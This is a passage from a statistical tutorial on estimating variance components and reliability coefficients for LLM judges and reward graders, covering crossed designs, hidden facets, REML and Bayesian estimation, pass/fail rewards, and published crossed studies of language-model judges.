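When three graders score every rollout once, σ²(rg:p) and σ²(e) merge into a single residual of 0.30, and the other four estimates are correct.

For many purposes the residual doesn't need to be split. The relative error variance within a prompt is 0.30 for one grader and one call, and 0.30/ng for ng graders with one call each. But without splitting the residual, the team can't predict the value of more calls to the same grader. Four calls to one grader would reduce the error variance to 0.075 if the residual were all call variation, and would leave it at 0.30 if it were all disagreement between graders. The coefficient for four calls could therefore be anything from 0.57 to 0.84. In the running example it is 0.73.

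A reinforcement learning experiment shows how large such a residual can be. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions, which are short programs that reward an agent for progress in a simple game or a simulated robot task. They wanted to know whether an agent's final performance depends more on which program the model happened to write or on chance during training. On four tasks they trained an agent with every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds, once each. The results were these shares of the variance in performance:

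| Task | Reward function | Seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

On DoorKey the residual is so small that its composition hardly matters, but on KeyCorridor it is half of the variance. It may come from interaction, where some reward functions work only with some seeds, or from chance differences between runs with the same function and seed. Wang and colleagues suggest that interaction may play a larger role on this harder task, but one run per combination can't separate interaction from chance. A second run of each combination could separate them only if something other than the seed varied between runs. If the seed fixes all the randomness, the second run is a copy of the first and the whole residual is interaction.

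With only five reward functions and five seeds, the shares are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the reward function's share is 66 to 100 percent on DoorKey and 0 to 90 percent on KeyCorridor. Only the DoorKey result supports a conclusion about which source dominates.

The crossed design was still a clear improvement on an earlier analysis in the same paper, which varied one factor at a time. Wang and colleagues had trained one reward function with ten seeds, and then ten reward functions with one seed. The variance across seeds contains the seed component and the whole residual, and the variance across functions contains the function component and the whole residual, so the two shares together count the residual twice. Based on the crossed estimates for Reacher, the shares should come to about 77 and 81 percent, a total of 157 percent. The published seed figures for the two robot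 tasks were much higher, at 276 and 440 percent, because they depended on one reward function and one seed that may not have been typical.

It is also a mistake to vary prompts and graders one at a time. A team that scores one rollout with ten graders, and then ten rollouts with one grader, has made 20 calls and still can't tell whether graders or rollouts contribute more variance.

### False crossing

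Software treats two factors as crossed if their labels repeat in the data file, as rollout numbers do from prompt to prompt. In the running example, the estimated variance components would then average zero for "rollout" and 0.40 for "prompt-by-rollout". The total is correct, but a team that reads only the "rollout" line would conclude that it makes no difference which answer the policy produced. Giving each rollout a unique label, such as the prompt number followed by the rollout number, prevents this error.

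This mistake is more damaging when it concerns the graders. Files of human ratings often have columns called "annotator 1" and "annotator 2", although different people fill them from row to row. If a new pair of graders scores each rollout and the team analyzes the columns as two graders, it would find no difference in leniency, because each column averages over many people. It would also find a residual of 0.70, where the same two people scoring every rollout would have left 0.30. More than a third of the 0.70 is general leniency, which would cancel within a prompt if the same graders scored every rollout. The team would wrongly conclude that its graders are equally strict but disagree badly about individual answers.

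Whether a random seed is a genuine shared level depends on what it controls. Seed 7 might give every reward function the same starting network and the same sequence of game layouts, in which case a lucky start could help all of them. A seed used to sample rollouts has no such shared effect, because the same random numbers pick unrelated words for a geometry problem and a contract summary, and nothing about seed 7 would make both answers better. The seed estimates of zero on DoorKey and KeyCorridor are what we would expect if the seed number were only a label, though five seeds are too few to be sure.

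Repeat calls raise the same issue as seeds. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) sets out a protocol for giving a language model the same prompt many times and counting the brands it recommends. One remedy it proposes for dependence between repeated answers is a statistical model with separate random terms for prompt, iteration and language model. If all prompts share one term for "iteration 3", the statistical model treats iterations as crossed with prompts, which is wrong unless the third iterations had something else in common, such as the day they were run. The protocol's rule for choosing the number of runs avoids this problem because it uses only the variance between and within combinations of prompt and language model.

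The opposite mistake is to treat a crossed factor as nested. *Brittlebench*, a test of how much small changes to benchmark questions affect language models, has a grid of data in which the same kinds of change, such as typos, added quotation marks and paraphrases, recur for every question. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, nevertheless split the variance into only two parts:

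Variance of correctness = variance between questions' averages + average variance within a question

The within-question part made up about half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It combines three sources: changes that lower accuracy on all questions, changes that affect only some questions, and chance variation between runs.

Merging the general effect of each kind of change with the rest does little harm here. If accuracy ranged over 10 points from the mildest kind of change to the worst, the variance between kinds would be at most 0.0025, compared with 0.21 for the correctness of a single answer at 70 percent accuracy. The lack of repeat runs is a bigger problem. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so they describe the within-question part as an upper bound on the effect of the changes. A study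 that scores each rollout under several wordings of a grading instruction, with one call per wording, has the same limitation.

### Hidden facets

A facet with only one condition in a study is hidden. The data contain no contrast that could reveal its effect, so the analysis treats it as fixed. Brennan calls this "the problem of one", and the study with a single grader is an example. Teams usually notice when they have only one grader, but may not notice that all their graders shared one grading instruction.

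Brennan describes a study in which several raters mark essays on one topic. Some writers do better on that topic than they would on others, which raises their marks from every rater. The apparent universe-score variance is therefore σ²(p) + σ²(pz), where p is the writer and z is the topic. If the investigator wants to draw conclusions about other topics, σ²(pz) should count as error, so the study's coefficient is too high and its error estimate is too low.

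The running example could have this problem if its three graders are different models that all used the same grading instruction. Suppose that 0.08 (another invented number) of the estimated 0.40 rollout variance comes from how well the rollouts suit this particular wording. Across all acceptable wordings, the within-prompt coefficient for one grader and one call is 0.32/0.70 = 0.46 instead of 0.57. With four graders it is 0.67 instead of 0.84. Adding more graders can't raise it above 0.80 as long as they all use the same instruction.

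A team that has settled on its wording can keep the higher figures. It cannot fix the day of scoring in the same way, because training will take place on other days. Żatuchin points out that a provider can change its batching, numerical precision, safety layers or routing without announcing a new version, and recommends comparing score distributions from separate periods.

Batching the grader calls can also hide a facet. If all the rollouts for a prompt go to the grader in one batch, any shift in the whole batch's scores is counted as prompt variance and cancels when those rollouts are compared with each other. If each batch instead holds both calls for one rollout, the shift is counted as rollout variance. The repeat calls then agree better than independent calls would, and the rollouts appear to differ more than they do. Sending the calls in random order, with the two calls for a rollout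 in different batches, prevents both problems.

Repeating the study does not reveal a hidden facet if every repetition has the same gap in its design. Brennan describes testing organisations that defend their essay scoring by citing high correlations between two raters in many separate analyses, each with a different topic. Each analysis counts σ²(pz) as signal, so their average does too. Likewise, a team might call five judges twice each on five separate sets of rollouts and find a coefficient of about 0.71 every time. The similar coefficients would not show whether the judges agree with each other.

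Żatuchin reports a coefficient of 0.96 for five runs on each of 250 questions. Those runs repeated the same wording, and the protocol treats the effect of rephrasing as outside the scope of a single-prompt audit. For five versions of one gift question, the coefficient was only 0.27, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because those versions differed much less from one another than 250 separate questions do. The evidence also needs some caution because the data come from the author's own research group, the protocol is part of a commercial product, and the current figures replace earlier ones that came from synthetic data.

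Sometimes a hidden random facet is tied to a fixed one. A team might regard its two criteria, correctness and politeness, as fixed and its judges as replaceable. If each criterion has its own single judge, no analysis can treat criteria as fixed and judges as random. Brennan has a parallel example with two fixed types of essay and one topic of each type. The correct coefficient, with two raters per essay, is 0.78. Treating both type and topic as random gives 0.68, and treating both as fixed gives 0.92. Brennan recommends reporting these two values as a range when no better study is available. The range is wide, but either value alone would treat one of the facets incorrectly.

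For a trained grader, the training data are another hidden facet. Brennan notes that an automated scoring engine might have produced different scores if it had been trained on a different set of marked essays from the same population. A scalar reward model depends on its sample of human choices in the same way. Developers often validate scoring engines against human raters. In Brennan's view, this gives the engine a privileged status, because the analysis allows for different humans but not for different training essays. Validating a judge against human ratings has the same asymmetry if the study includes several people but only one version of the judge.

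### A small crossed study beside the main log

A team does not have to cross everything. Brennan suggests adding a smaller study with at least two conditions of the missing facet.

Suppose the log covers 5,000 prompts with four rollouts each, all scored once by one grader. The team picks 20 of these prompts at random and has three graders, including the original one, score their rollouts twice. This takes 480 calls, compared with the 20,000 in the log. On average, the small study will give 0.30 for σ²(rg:p) + σ²(e) and 0.15 for σ²(pg). Subtracting them from the log's estimates, as engineers subtract gauge variance from production variance, gives

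σ²(r:p) = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

σ²(p) = 1.15 − 0.15 = 1.00

Combining the log with the small study estimates σ²(p) and σ²(r:p) much more precisely than the small study alone. If the effects are normally distributed, 20 prompts would give standard errors of about 0.38 for σ²(p) and 0.09 for σ²(r:p). Adding the log reduces these to about 0.05 and 0.03. The log does not improve the estimate of σ²(g), whose precision depends on how many graders the small study includes.

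The subtraction assumes that the log's grader is typical. If that grader is unusually erratic, the log contains more error than the average for the three graders, and the rollout estimate stays too high. The team can check this by including the original grader in the small study. The prompts should also be a random sample of those in the log. If the team picked only prompts on which it expected graders to disagree, it would subtract too much.

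Rollouts are stored text, so a team can collect the missing graders' scores long after the training run. The original grader should rescore the sample at the same time, because otherwise a difference between the old and new scores could come from either the change of grader or the later scoring date.

Large examinations use the same approach. In *Modeling Measurement Facets and Assessing Generalizability in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, Gao, Brennan and Guo (2015) combined several analyses because no single design could separate all the facets of interest. They describe the resulting estimates of error and reliability as approximate, and the subtraction above is approximate too.

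### Graders that overlap

With many graders, even a small crossed study becomes expensive. Each grader can instead score only some of the rollouts, provided that the sets they score overlap.

Suppose Graders 1 and 2 score half of the prompts, Graders 3 and 4 score the other half, and the first half averages 0.8 points higher. Its prompts may be easier or its graders more lenient, and we can't tell which from the scores. If Graders 2 and 3 also score some of the same rollouts, and Grader 2 averages 0.6 points higher on them, leniency probably explains most of the gap. Statisticians call a design connected if a chain of shared rollouts links every pair of graders.

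Comparisons between graders are less precise when they run through a long chain of other graders, because each link adds error. In the running example, if two graders share 10 prompts with four rollouts each and score every rollout once, the standard error of the difference in their leniency is about 0.21 points. If they are linked only through a third grader, with different prompts in each link, it is 0.30. With five links it is 0.47, about the same as the grader standard deviation of 0.5 that the team is trying to measure. If one grader scores everything, every other pair is at most two links apart.

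Another option is to assign two graders to each prompt and rotate the pairs so that every pair grades the same number of prompts. Six graders form 15 pairs, so with 60 prompts each pair grades four. With four rollouts per prompt and two calls per grader on each rollout, this design takes 960 calls, compared with 2,880 for full crossing.

Graders who share a prompt should all score every rollout of it. If two graders overlap on only one rollout per prompt, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the prompt or about that rollout, and σ²(pg) and σ²(rg:p) again can't be separated. Each grader should also score some of the shared rollouts at least twice, so that σ²(e) can be estimated separately.

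These savings come with a harder calculation. Li (2019), in *Estimation of Variance Components of Sparse Data Due to Different Rating Plans*, observes that when only a fraction of the raters score each answer, the data do not fit any of the standard designs. Subtracting mean squares requires every cell to be full, so a connected but incomplete design needs an estimator that can handle missing scores.

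## Estimation with missing scores, few graders and pass/fail rewards

In a balanced design, every rollout's average includes the same graders, so their general leniency cancels when we compare rollouts. This no longer holds if even one cell is missing. Suppose Grader 2 had never scored rollout A in the earlier eight-score example. The remaining scores are Grader 1's 7 and 6 for A and 6 and 7 for B, and Grader 2's two 9s for B. B's average is now 1.25 points above A's, although the only grader who scored both rollouts gave them the same average.

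In a balanced design with the components of the running example, the difference between two such rollout averages has a variance of 1.00. With the cell missing, the variance is 1.30, and 0.20 of that comes from σ²(g) and σ²(pg), which don't appear in the balanced formula for rollouts. Their multipliers depend on which scores are missing, so a single table of expected mean squares can't cover every case.

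The sums of squares also stop being unique. We can fit the rollout averages first and then see what the graders add, or start with the graders:

| Order of fitting | Rollouts | Graders | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts first | 2.08 | 6.25 | 1.00 | 9.33 |
| Graders first | 0.00 | 8.33 | 1.00 | 9.33 |

With all eight scores, the rollout sum of squares was 0.5 in either order.

### Henderson's methods

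In 1953 Charles Henderson proposed three ways to extend the mean-square calculation to unbalanced data, which Al-Sarraj and von Rosen (2007) compare in *Improving Henderson's method 3 approach when estimating variance components*. Method 1 uses the same kinds of sums as the balanced calculation but computes their expected values for the scores that exist. It requires every factor to be random. Method 2 estimates any fixed effects, subtracts them from the data and applies Method 1, but it can't handle interactions between fixed and random factors. Method 3 can handle these interactions. It fits a series of models, each with one more factor, and uses the reduction in the unexplained sum of squares at each step.

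If we leave out the interaction to keep the example small, the residual variance for the six scores is 1/3. If we fit the graders first, the rollout sum of squares is 0 and its expected value is 2σ²(r:p) + σ²(e), so the estimated rollout component is (0 − 0.33)/2 = −0.17. The other order gives an estimate of −0.08. Both estimators are unbiased, and Al-Sarraj and von Rosen say it is not clear which set of estimates to prefer.

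All three methods are quick, require no strong assumptions about distributions and reduce to the usual calculation for balanced data. Their main practical weakness is that they give no measure of uncertainty. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) notes that Brennan called this the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory.

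### Likelihood and Bayesian estimates

Maximum likelihood assumes a full model of the scores, usually with normally distributed effects, and finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable. It can handle missing scores because the likelihood includes only the scores that exist. However, ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates variances. For a simple sample of n values, it divides the sum of squares by n instead of n − 1. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects this by using only the part of the data that doesn't depend on the fixed effects. In the running example, that part is the differences between scores, because μ cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

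Corbeil and Searle (1976), in *Restricted Maximum Likelihood (REML) Estimation of Variance Components in the Mixed Model*, compared the methods on a data set with three rows, two columns and three observations per cell, and again after dropping two observations. Rows were fixed. The column and interaction components below are multiples of the error variance:

| Data and method | Columns | Interaction | Error variance |
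|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, mean squares | 21.55 | 0.32 | 69.78 |
| Balanced, maximum likelihood | 10.81 | 0 | 69.51 |
| Balanced, REML | 21.55 | 0.32 | 69.78 |
| Unbalanced, Henderson's Method 3 | 18.42 | 0.35 | 78.63 |
| Unbalanced, maximum likelihood | 9.33 | 0 | 77.53 |
| Unbalanced, REML | 18.57 | 0.34 | 78.84 |

Maximum likelihood halves the column component because there are only two columns. With three graders, it would reduce σ²(g) by about a third. REML avoids this, and on the balanced data its estimates match the mean-square estimates exactly. According to Michigan State University's *Lecture 16* (2017), this match holds in simple balanced designs only when none of the mean-square estimates is negative. The running example is balanced and has no negative estimates, so REML would return the same six components.

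A Bayesian multilevel model uses the same likelihood but adds a prior distribution for each variance component. It produces a posterior distribution, which is a range of values with their probabilities. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes this from empirical Bayes, which keeps only the best-supported value of each component and so discards the uncertainty about it.

Ten Hove and colleagues simulated ratings with planned gaps and compared a Bayesian method with two maximum-likelihood methods. For continuous scores, they preferred maximum-likelihood estimation of a random-effects model on every criterion, including accuracy and computing time. For binary scores, however, their chapter *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs* found that the Bayesian method was more accurate but slow.

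These results assume that whether a score is missing does not depend on what the score would have been. This assumption holds if the team assigned graders at random, but fails if a judge refuses to score the answers it would have marked lowest. Neither likelihood estimation nor a standard prior will correct for such refusals.

### A coefficient for graders who partly overlap

When graders only partly overlap, some of their general leniency counts as error in comparisons between responses. Putka and colleagues (2008), in *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research*, proposed a coefficient that includes the right share of it:

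G(q,k) = σ²(signal) / [σ²(signal) + q σ²(g) + σ²(residual)/k]

Here k is the harmonic mean of the number of graders per response. If half the responses have one grader and half have three, k is 1.5 instead of 2, because the responses with one grader contribute most of the error. The multiplier q follows from the variance of the difference between two averages. If responses i and j have k(i) and k(j) graders and share c of them, then

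q = 1/k − average of c / [k(i) k(j)]

where the average is over all pairs of responses. With full crossing, q is 0 and the coefficient equals Eρ². With no shared graders, q is 1/k and it equals Φ.

Suppose a team samples one response for each of many prompts and gives each response to two of six graders, using all 15 pairs equally often. Then q is about 1/3. With the running example's variance components and one call per grader, the coefficient is 1.40/(1.40 + 0.08 + 0.225) = 0.82. It would be 0.86 if the same two graders scored every response, and 0.80 if each response got a new pair.

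For training within a prompt, the team should average only over pairs of rollouts for the same prompt, and q should multiply σ²(pg) as well as σ²(g). If each rollout goes to one of three graders at random, q is 2/3 and the coefficient is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.27 + 0.30) = 0.41. If one grader scores all the rollouts for a prompt, q is 0 and the coefficient returns to 0.57.

In Putka and colleagues' simulations, G(q,k) was at least as precise as the usual correlations in every condition. Its advantage grew when graders overlapped more and when their leniency varied more relative to the real differences. Even so, people often analyse partly overlapping ratings as if they were fully crossed or fully nested, which *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* calls inappropriate.

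### Negative estimates

Although a variance can't be negative, its estimate can be, because it is computed from the difference between two mean squares. Suppose Grader 1 gives rollout A an 8 and rollout B a 6, while Grader 2 gives A a 6 and B an 8. Both rollouts average 7, so the rollout mean square is 0. Each score is one point away from what the averages predict, so the interaction mean square is 4. The estimated rollout variance is (0 − 4)/2 = −2. It is negative because the rollout averages are closer together than we would expect from graders who disagree this much, even if the rollouts were equally good.

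Small studies often produce negative variance estimates by chance. In a pilot with the variance components of the running example but only five prompts, the estimate of σ²(g) would be negative about one time in eight, assuming normal effects. If the graders didn't differ in general leniency at all, it would be negative 59 percent of the time.

The simplest response to a negative variance estimate is to report it as zero but keep the negative value in the remaining calculations. This rounding up makes the reported values too high on average, because it raises the estimates that fell below zero without lowering any that were too high. A team that pools estimates from several studies should therefore average the original values, including the negative ones.

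Another response is to drop the term and refit the model. Suppose the repeat-call mean square is 0.20, as before, but the rollout-by-grader mean square is 0.18. The estimate of σ²(rg:p) is then −0.01. Dropping that term pools the two mean squares into a new σ²(e) of 0.193 and changes σ²(r:p) from 0.437 to 0.434. REML does this automatically, so its estimates no longer match those from the mean squares. The change is harmless here, but refitting can delete a term that matters. In Corbeil and Searle's example, maximum likelihood removed an interaction whose variance was estimated at 22.32 from the mean squares, a change they called "radical".

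The term's variance cannot be negative, which changes the test of whether to drop it. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the usual likelihood-ratio statistic then follows an equal mixture of chi-square distributions with zero and one degrees of freedom. At the 5 percent level, the threshold is 2.71 instead of 3.84.

A prior that gives no probability to negative variances avoids both truncation and refitting. From the posterior, a team might conclude that σ²(rg:p) is probably below 0.02, which is more informative than an estimate of zero. But the posterior mean is always above zero, and with few graders it depends heavily on the prior, so a team should try several priors.

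A large negative estimate usually indicates a problem with the data. For example, some training systems subtract each prompt's average reward from its scores. If a team analyses these adjusted scores in the running example, the prompt mean square is 0 and σ²(p) is (0 − 2.80 − 1.60 + 0.40)/24 = −0.17. Setting this estimate to zero would hide that the team analysed the wrong scores.

### How precise the components are

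The estimate of σ²(g) in the running example rests on 1,200 scores, but the grader mean square has only two degrees of freedom because there are three graders. If grader effects are normal, two times the mean square divided by its expected value follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. Ninety-five percent of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38, so the interval for the expected mean square runs from

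203.2/7.38 = 27.5 to 203.2/0.051 ≈ 4,013

using the unrounded value in the second division. Subtracting the prompt-by-grader mean square of 1.60, which the study estimates well, and dividing by 400 gives an interval for σ²(g) of 0.065 to 10.0. The same calculation with more graders and the same mean squares per grader gives:

| Graders | Interval for σ²(g) | Interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
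| 3 | 0.065 to 10.0 | 0.25 to 3.2 points |
| 10 | 0.12 to 0.84 | 0.34 to 0.92 points |
| 30 | 0.16 to 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.67 points |

More prompts would hardly narrow the interval, which would still run from 0.068 to 9.9 with three graders and unlimited prompts. The upper limit corresponds to a standard deviation of about three points between graders. That is hard to believe for competent graders on a scale from 0 to 10, so a prior can reasonably exclude it. Treating the three graders as fixed would also remove the wide interval, but ten Hove and her co-authors argue in their guidelines that raters should seldom, if ever, be fixed in a reliability study.

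Most error variances combine several mean squares. Satterthwaite's method treats the combination as if it were one mean square and gives it an approximate number of degrees of freedom:

df = (Σ cᵢMSᵢ)² / Σ [(cᵢMSᵢ)²/dfᵢ]

where each cᵢ is a multiplier. The relative error variance within a prompt, for one grader and one call, is half of MS(rg:p) plus half of MS(e), or 0.30. Its degrees of freedom are 600 and its interval is 0.27 to 0.34.

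The method works badly when one important mean square has very few degrees of freedom. For the absolute error variance of 0.70, it gives 15 degrees of freedom and an interval of 0.38 to 1.7. The lower limit is implausible because the terms other than general leniency already add up to 0.45, and the study estimates them well. The modified large-sample method uses each mean square's own degrees of freedom to calculate how far that mean square could be from its expected value, then combines the squared distances. Its interval is 0.51 to 10.5, which reflects the uncertainty from having only three graders. Graybill and Wang developed this approach in a 1980 paper.

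A bootstrap avoids the normal assumption by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data with replacement and rerunning the analysis on each. Drawing new prompts shows how much the results depend on the choice of prompts, but keeps the same three graders. Drawing new graders from a set of three isn't much use either, because one sample in nine consists of the same grader three times, and the variance between graders in the new samples averages only two-thirds of the original estimate. Brennan's work on bootstrap procedures corrects this underestimate, but no correction can add information about graders who were not in the study.

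Ten Hove and colleagues' preferred method uses Monte Carlo intervals, which draw many plausible sets of components from the fitted model's estimated uncertainty and recalculate the coefficient for each set. The intervals depend on how good that estimate is. Corbeil and Searle had only two columns, and their estimated column ratio of 21.55 had a standard error of 32 (an estimated variance of 1,025). They considered it impractical to draw conclusions from such figures.

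In the running example, the interval for σ²(r:p) is about 0.31 to 0.53, which is proportionally much wider than the interval for the relative error variance. The coefficient Eρ² depends on both, so its interval runs from roughly 0.51 to 0.64 even if we treat the error variance as known. The difference in precision is larger when a team compares policies. Four checkpoints leave three degrees of freedom, so the expected value of their mean square could be anywhere from a third of the observed value to 14 times that value. Error variances are often easier to estimate because every prompt and rollout adds information about them, while only comparing more objects adds information about the signal. Absolute error is an exception when there are few graders.

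### Pass/fail rewards

Many rewards are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the probability of a pass is P, the variance of the score is P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and 0.0099 when P is 0.99, so the variance components change with difficulty even if the graders stay the same.

What this variance means depends on the grader. A program that runs a fixed set of tests gives the same rollout the same result every time. On a prompt where half the rollouts pass, the variance of 0.25 is therefore all real variation between rollouts, as far as those tests are concerned. A language-model judge may pass the same rollout on one call and fail it on the next. Stanford AIMS Lab separates the two sources as follows:

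Variance of score = variance of P + average of P(1 − P)

Suppose the probability P that a judge passes a rollout is 0.9 for half of a prompt's rollouts and 0.5 for the other half. The variance of P is 0.04 and the average of P(1 − P) is 0.17, so differences between rollouts account for 19 percent of the variance of a single score. Averaging five calls per rollout would raise that share to 54 percent.

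The mean-square calculation still gives unbiased components on this raw scale. The chi-square intervals are less trustworthy because pass/fail scores are not normal, and the components describe only prompts of similar difficulty. A logistic mixed model instead puts the effects on the log-odds of a pass:

log[P/(1 − P)] = μ + ν(p) + ν(r:p) + ν(g) + ν(pg) + ν(rg:p)

There is no separate repeat-call effect because P already determines how much the calls vary. Here are two graders whose log-odds are 0.5 above and 0.5 below the average, on a medium prompt with average log-odds of 0 and an easy prompt with average log-odds of 3:

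| | Medium prompt | Easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader passes | 62% | 97% |
| Strict grader passes | 38% | 92% |
| Variance of P between the two graders | 0.015 | 0.0005 |
| Repeat-call variance | 0.235 | 0.049 |

The difference between the graders is the same on the log-odds scale, but on the raw scale its variance is 28 times as large for the medium prompt. If prompts became easier, an analyst who looked only at raw scores might wrongly conclude that the graders had become more alike.

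Training uses the raw reward, so the raw scale shows how much of the reward variation is noise on the current prompts. It is also the right scale for the error in a reported pass rate. The log-odds scale is better for comparing disagreement within two sets of graders that scored prompts of different difficulty. To predict the noise on a new set of prompts, a team can fit the logistic model, simulate passes and fails at the expected difficulty, and calculate the variance components of the simulated scores.

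A coefficient can be much higher on the log-odds scale than on the raw scale because it leaves out the variation between calls. Stanford AIMS Lab describes it as the reliability we would have if we could observe the log-odds directly. When nearly every response passes, we can estimate the log-odds only imprecisely. Twenty calls on a rollout with P = 0.5 give a standard error of about 0.45 on the log-odds scale, compared with about 1.6 at P = 0.98. If all 20 calls pass, the estimate from that rollout alone is infinite, and a finite estimate requires a prior or the model's distribution for the other rollouts.

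### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

Scores from 1 to 10 are also bounded, and the steps between them may not be equal. An ordered logistic model assumes that a continuous hidden quantity determines the score through a series of cutpoints, so the grader gives a 4 when the quantity falls between the third and fourth cutpoints. A pass/fail score is the special case with one cutpoint.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that uses Bayesian models of this kind to test language-model graders and compare the models they grade at the same time. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, the framework handles pass/fail scores, ordered scores and counts, and the Bayesian models are available in an open-source package.

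Their examples follow a fictional researcher, Florence, who marks 100 answers on a scale from 1 to 10 and has a language model mark the same answers. She fits one model with a grader effect and one without, then compares how well they predict held-out scores. The model with the grader effect predicts them better, and its estimates indicate that the automated grader is stricter than Florence. Because the model's hidden scale has arbitrary units, she has to simulate scores from the fitted model to express the difference in points.

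Florence then adds more human and automated graders. Each grader's leniency comes from a normal distribution, with a separate mean and variance estimated for people and for language models. The variance, σ²(g), is on the hidden scale and has a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1, which puts half its probability below 1 and about 6 percent above 10. With three graders of each type, the data can do little to narrow this range, so the prior will strongly influence the estimated spread.

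In a later example, two language models answer each of four questions 25 times, and every grader scores all 200 answers. The hidden score is

φ = overall average + grader + language model + question + grader-by-question

Florence first calculates Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and gets a value below zero. Alpha alone cannot show where the disagreement comes from. She then simulates scores from the fitted model with each grader's general leniency removed, and alpha is substantially higher. The grader-by-question effects are also small. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from general leniency, which lowers Φ but not Eρ².

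A team that wants the six components of the running example would have to extend the model. The model has no term for the individual answer, so it treats two graders' scores for the same answer as no more closely related than scores for two different answers from the same language model to the same question. Without that term, it can't estimate σ²(r:p) or the reliability of comparisons within a prompt. It also assumes that all graders share the same cutpoints. Stanford AIMS Lab gives each rater its own cutpoints, which would allow for a judge that scores generously overall but almost never awards a 10.

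Dubois and colleagues simulated all their data. Their examples show how the method separates leniency from other disagreement when the data fit the model, but not how much real judges disagree.

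## What crossed studies of language-model judges have measured

Four studies from 2026 had several language-model judges score the same answers. Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* used student essays and called each judge three times. *CyclicJudge*, by Ziyi Zhu and colleagues, compared five policies on two benchmarks. Anand compared 42 systems on four sets of items. Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* includes a test of judges that label answers as safe or unsafe.

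| Study | Object of measurement | Main design | What the design can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | Essay | 977 essays on 8 prompts, 12 judges, 3 calls | All six components |
| *CyclicJudge* | Policy, one at a time | 80 questions with 10 rollouts, or 50 scenarios with 5; 5 judges, 1 call | σ²(p), σ²(r:p) and σ²(g); the other three share a residual |
| Anand | System | 42 systems, 17 to 42 items, 9 judges, 3 calls | Systems, items, judges, their interactions and calls, but not rollouts |
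| Messing | Average score of a set of answers | 141 answers, 3 judges, 5 grading instructions, 3 temperatures, 8 calls | Answers, judges' disagreement about answers, wording and residual, but not prompts from rollouts |

Song, Lee and Jiao had already estimated variance components in 2025 for language models that mark essays. According to Sunkavalli, their study did not cross judges from several providers with essays and repeated calls.

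### Disagreement about individual answers

Sunkavalli used practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Judges from four providers scored every essay at a temperature of 0.7. Essays on one exam question correspond to rollouts for one prompt, although different students wrote them.

| Component | Variance | Share of total | Standard deviation |
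|---|---|---|---|
| σ²(p), exam questions | 836 | 3.5% | 29 points |
| σ²(r:p), essays on one question | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 points |
| σ²(g), judges' general leniency | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 points |
| σ²(pg), judges and questions | 245 | 1.0% | 16 points |
| σ²(rg:p), judges and essays | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 points |
| σ²(e), repeat calls | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 points |

With one judge and one call, the coefficient Eρ² for comparing essays on the same question is 13,716/(13,716 + 3,471 + 1,877) = 0.72. If the effects are normally distributed, the judge would order about 82 percent of pairs correctly. Three calls to the same judge raise the coefficient to 0.77, and unlimited calls raise it to 0.80. Three judges with one call each give a coefficient of 0.88. Repeated calls add little because σ²(e), the only variance component they reduce, is about half the size of σ²(rg:p).

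For decisions that use the score itself, Φ is 0.59 with one judge and one call. The judges showed almost no leniency towards particular questions, possibly because one rubric covered all eight, but eight questions are too few for a precise estimate.

Messing measured the same kind of disagreement in a safety test. Four models each answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests, and three judges labelled the 141 usable answers as safe or unsafe. Each judge labelled every answer under five wordings of the grading instruction and at three temperatures, eight times per combination, for 50,760 calls in all. An item is one answer to one prompt, so the item component merges σ²(p) with σ²(r:p), and the item-by-judge component merges σ²(pg) with σ²(rg:p).

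The item-by-judge component made up 43.9 percent of the variance, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5 percent. About 94 percent of the labels were "safe", and the judges agreed about most answers, so the disagreement came from a few borderline cases. Messing regards the wording estimate as a lower bound because a language model wrote the alternative wordings as paraphrases, and instructions written by different people might vary more.

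A D-study based on these components predicts that using one judge instead of three would raise the variance of the average safety score by 106 percent, while doubling the items would lower it by 38.7 percent. Repeats again add little. A design with three judges and three wordings has a standard error 49 percent lower than one with a single judge, wording and call, and requires nine times as many calls. The full design, with five wordings and eight calls per judge and wording, requires 120 times as many calls as the single-call design and lowers the standard error by only another 3 percent.

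### Leniency and round-robin assignment

Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a general conversation benchmark, ten times each. The models also played the counsellor in 50 simulated mental-health sessions from the benchmark MindEval, five times each. The same five models then judged every answer once, on a scale from 1 to 10 for MT-Bench and 1 to 5 for MindEval. The components, estimated separately for each policy, were:

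| Policy | Scenario | Generation | Judge | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.947 | 1.486 |
| MT-Bench: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.503 | 1.130 |
| MT-Bench: GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.564 |
| MT-Bench: Gemini 3 Flash | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.661 |
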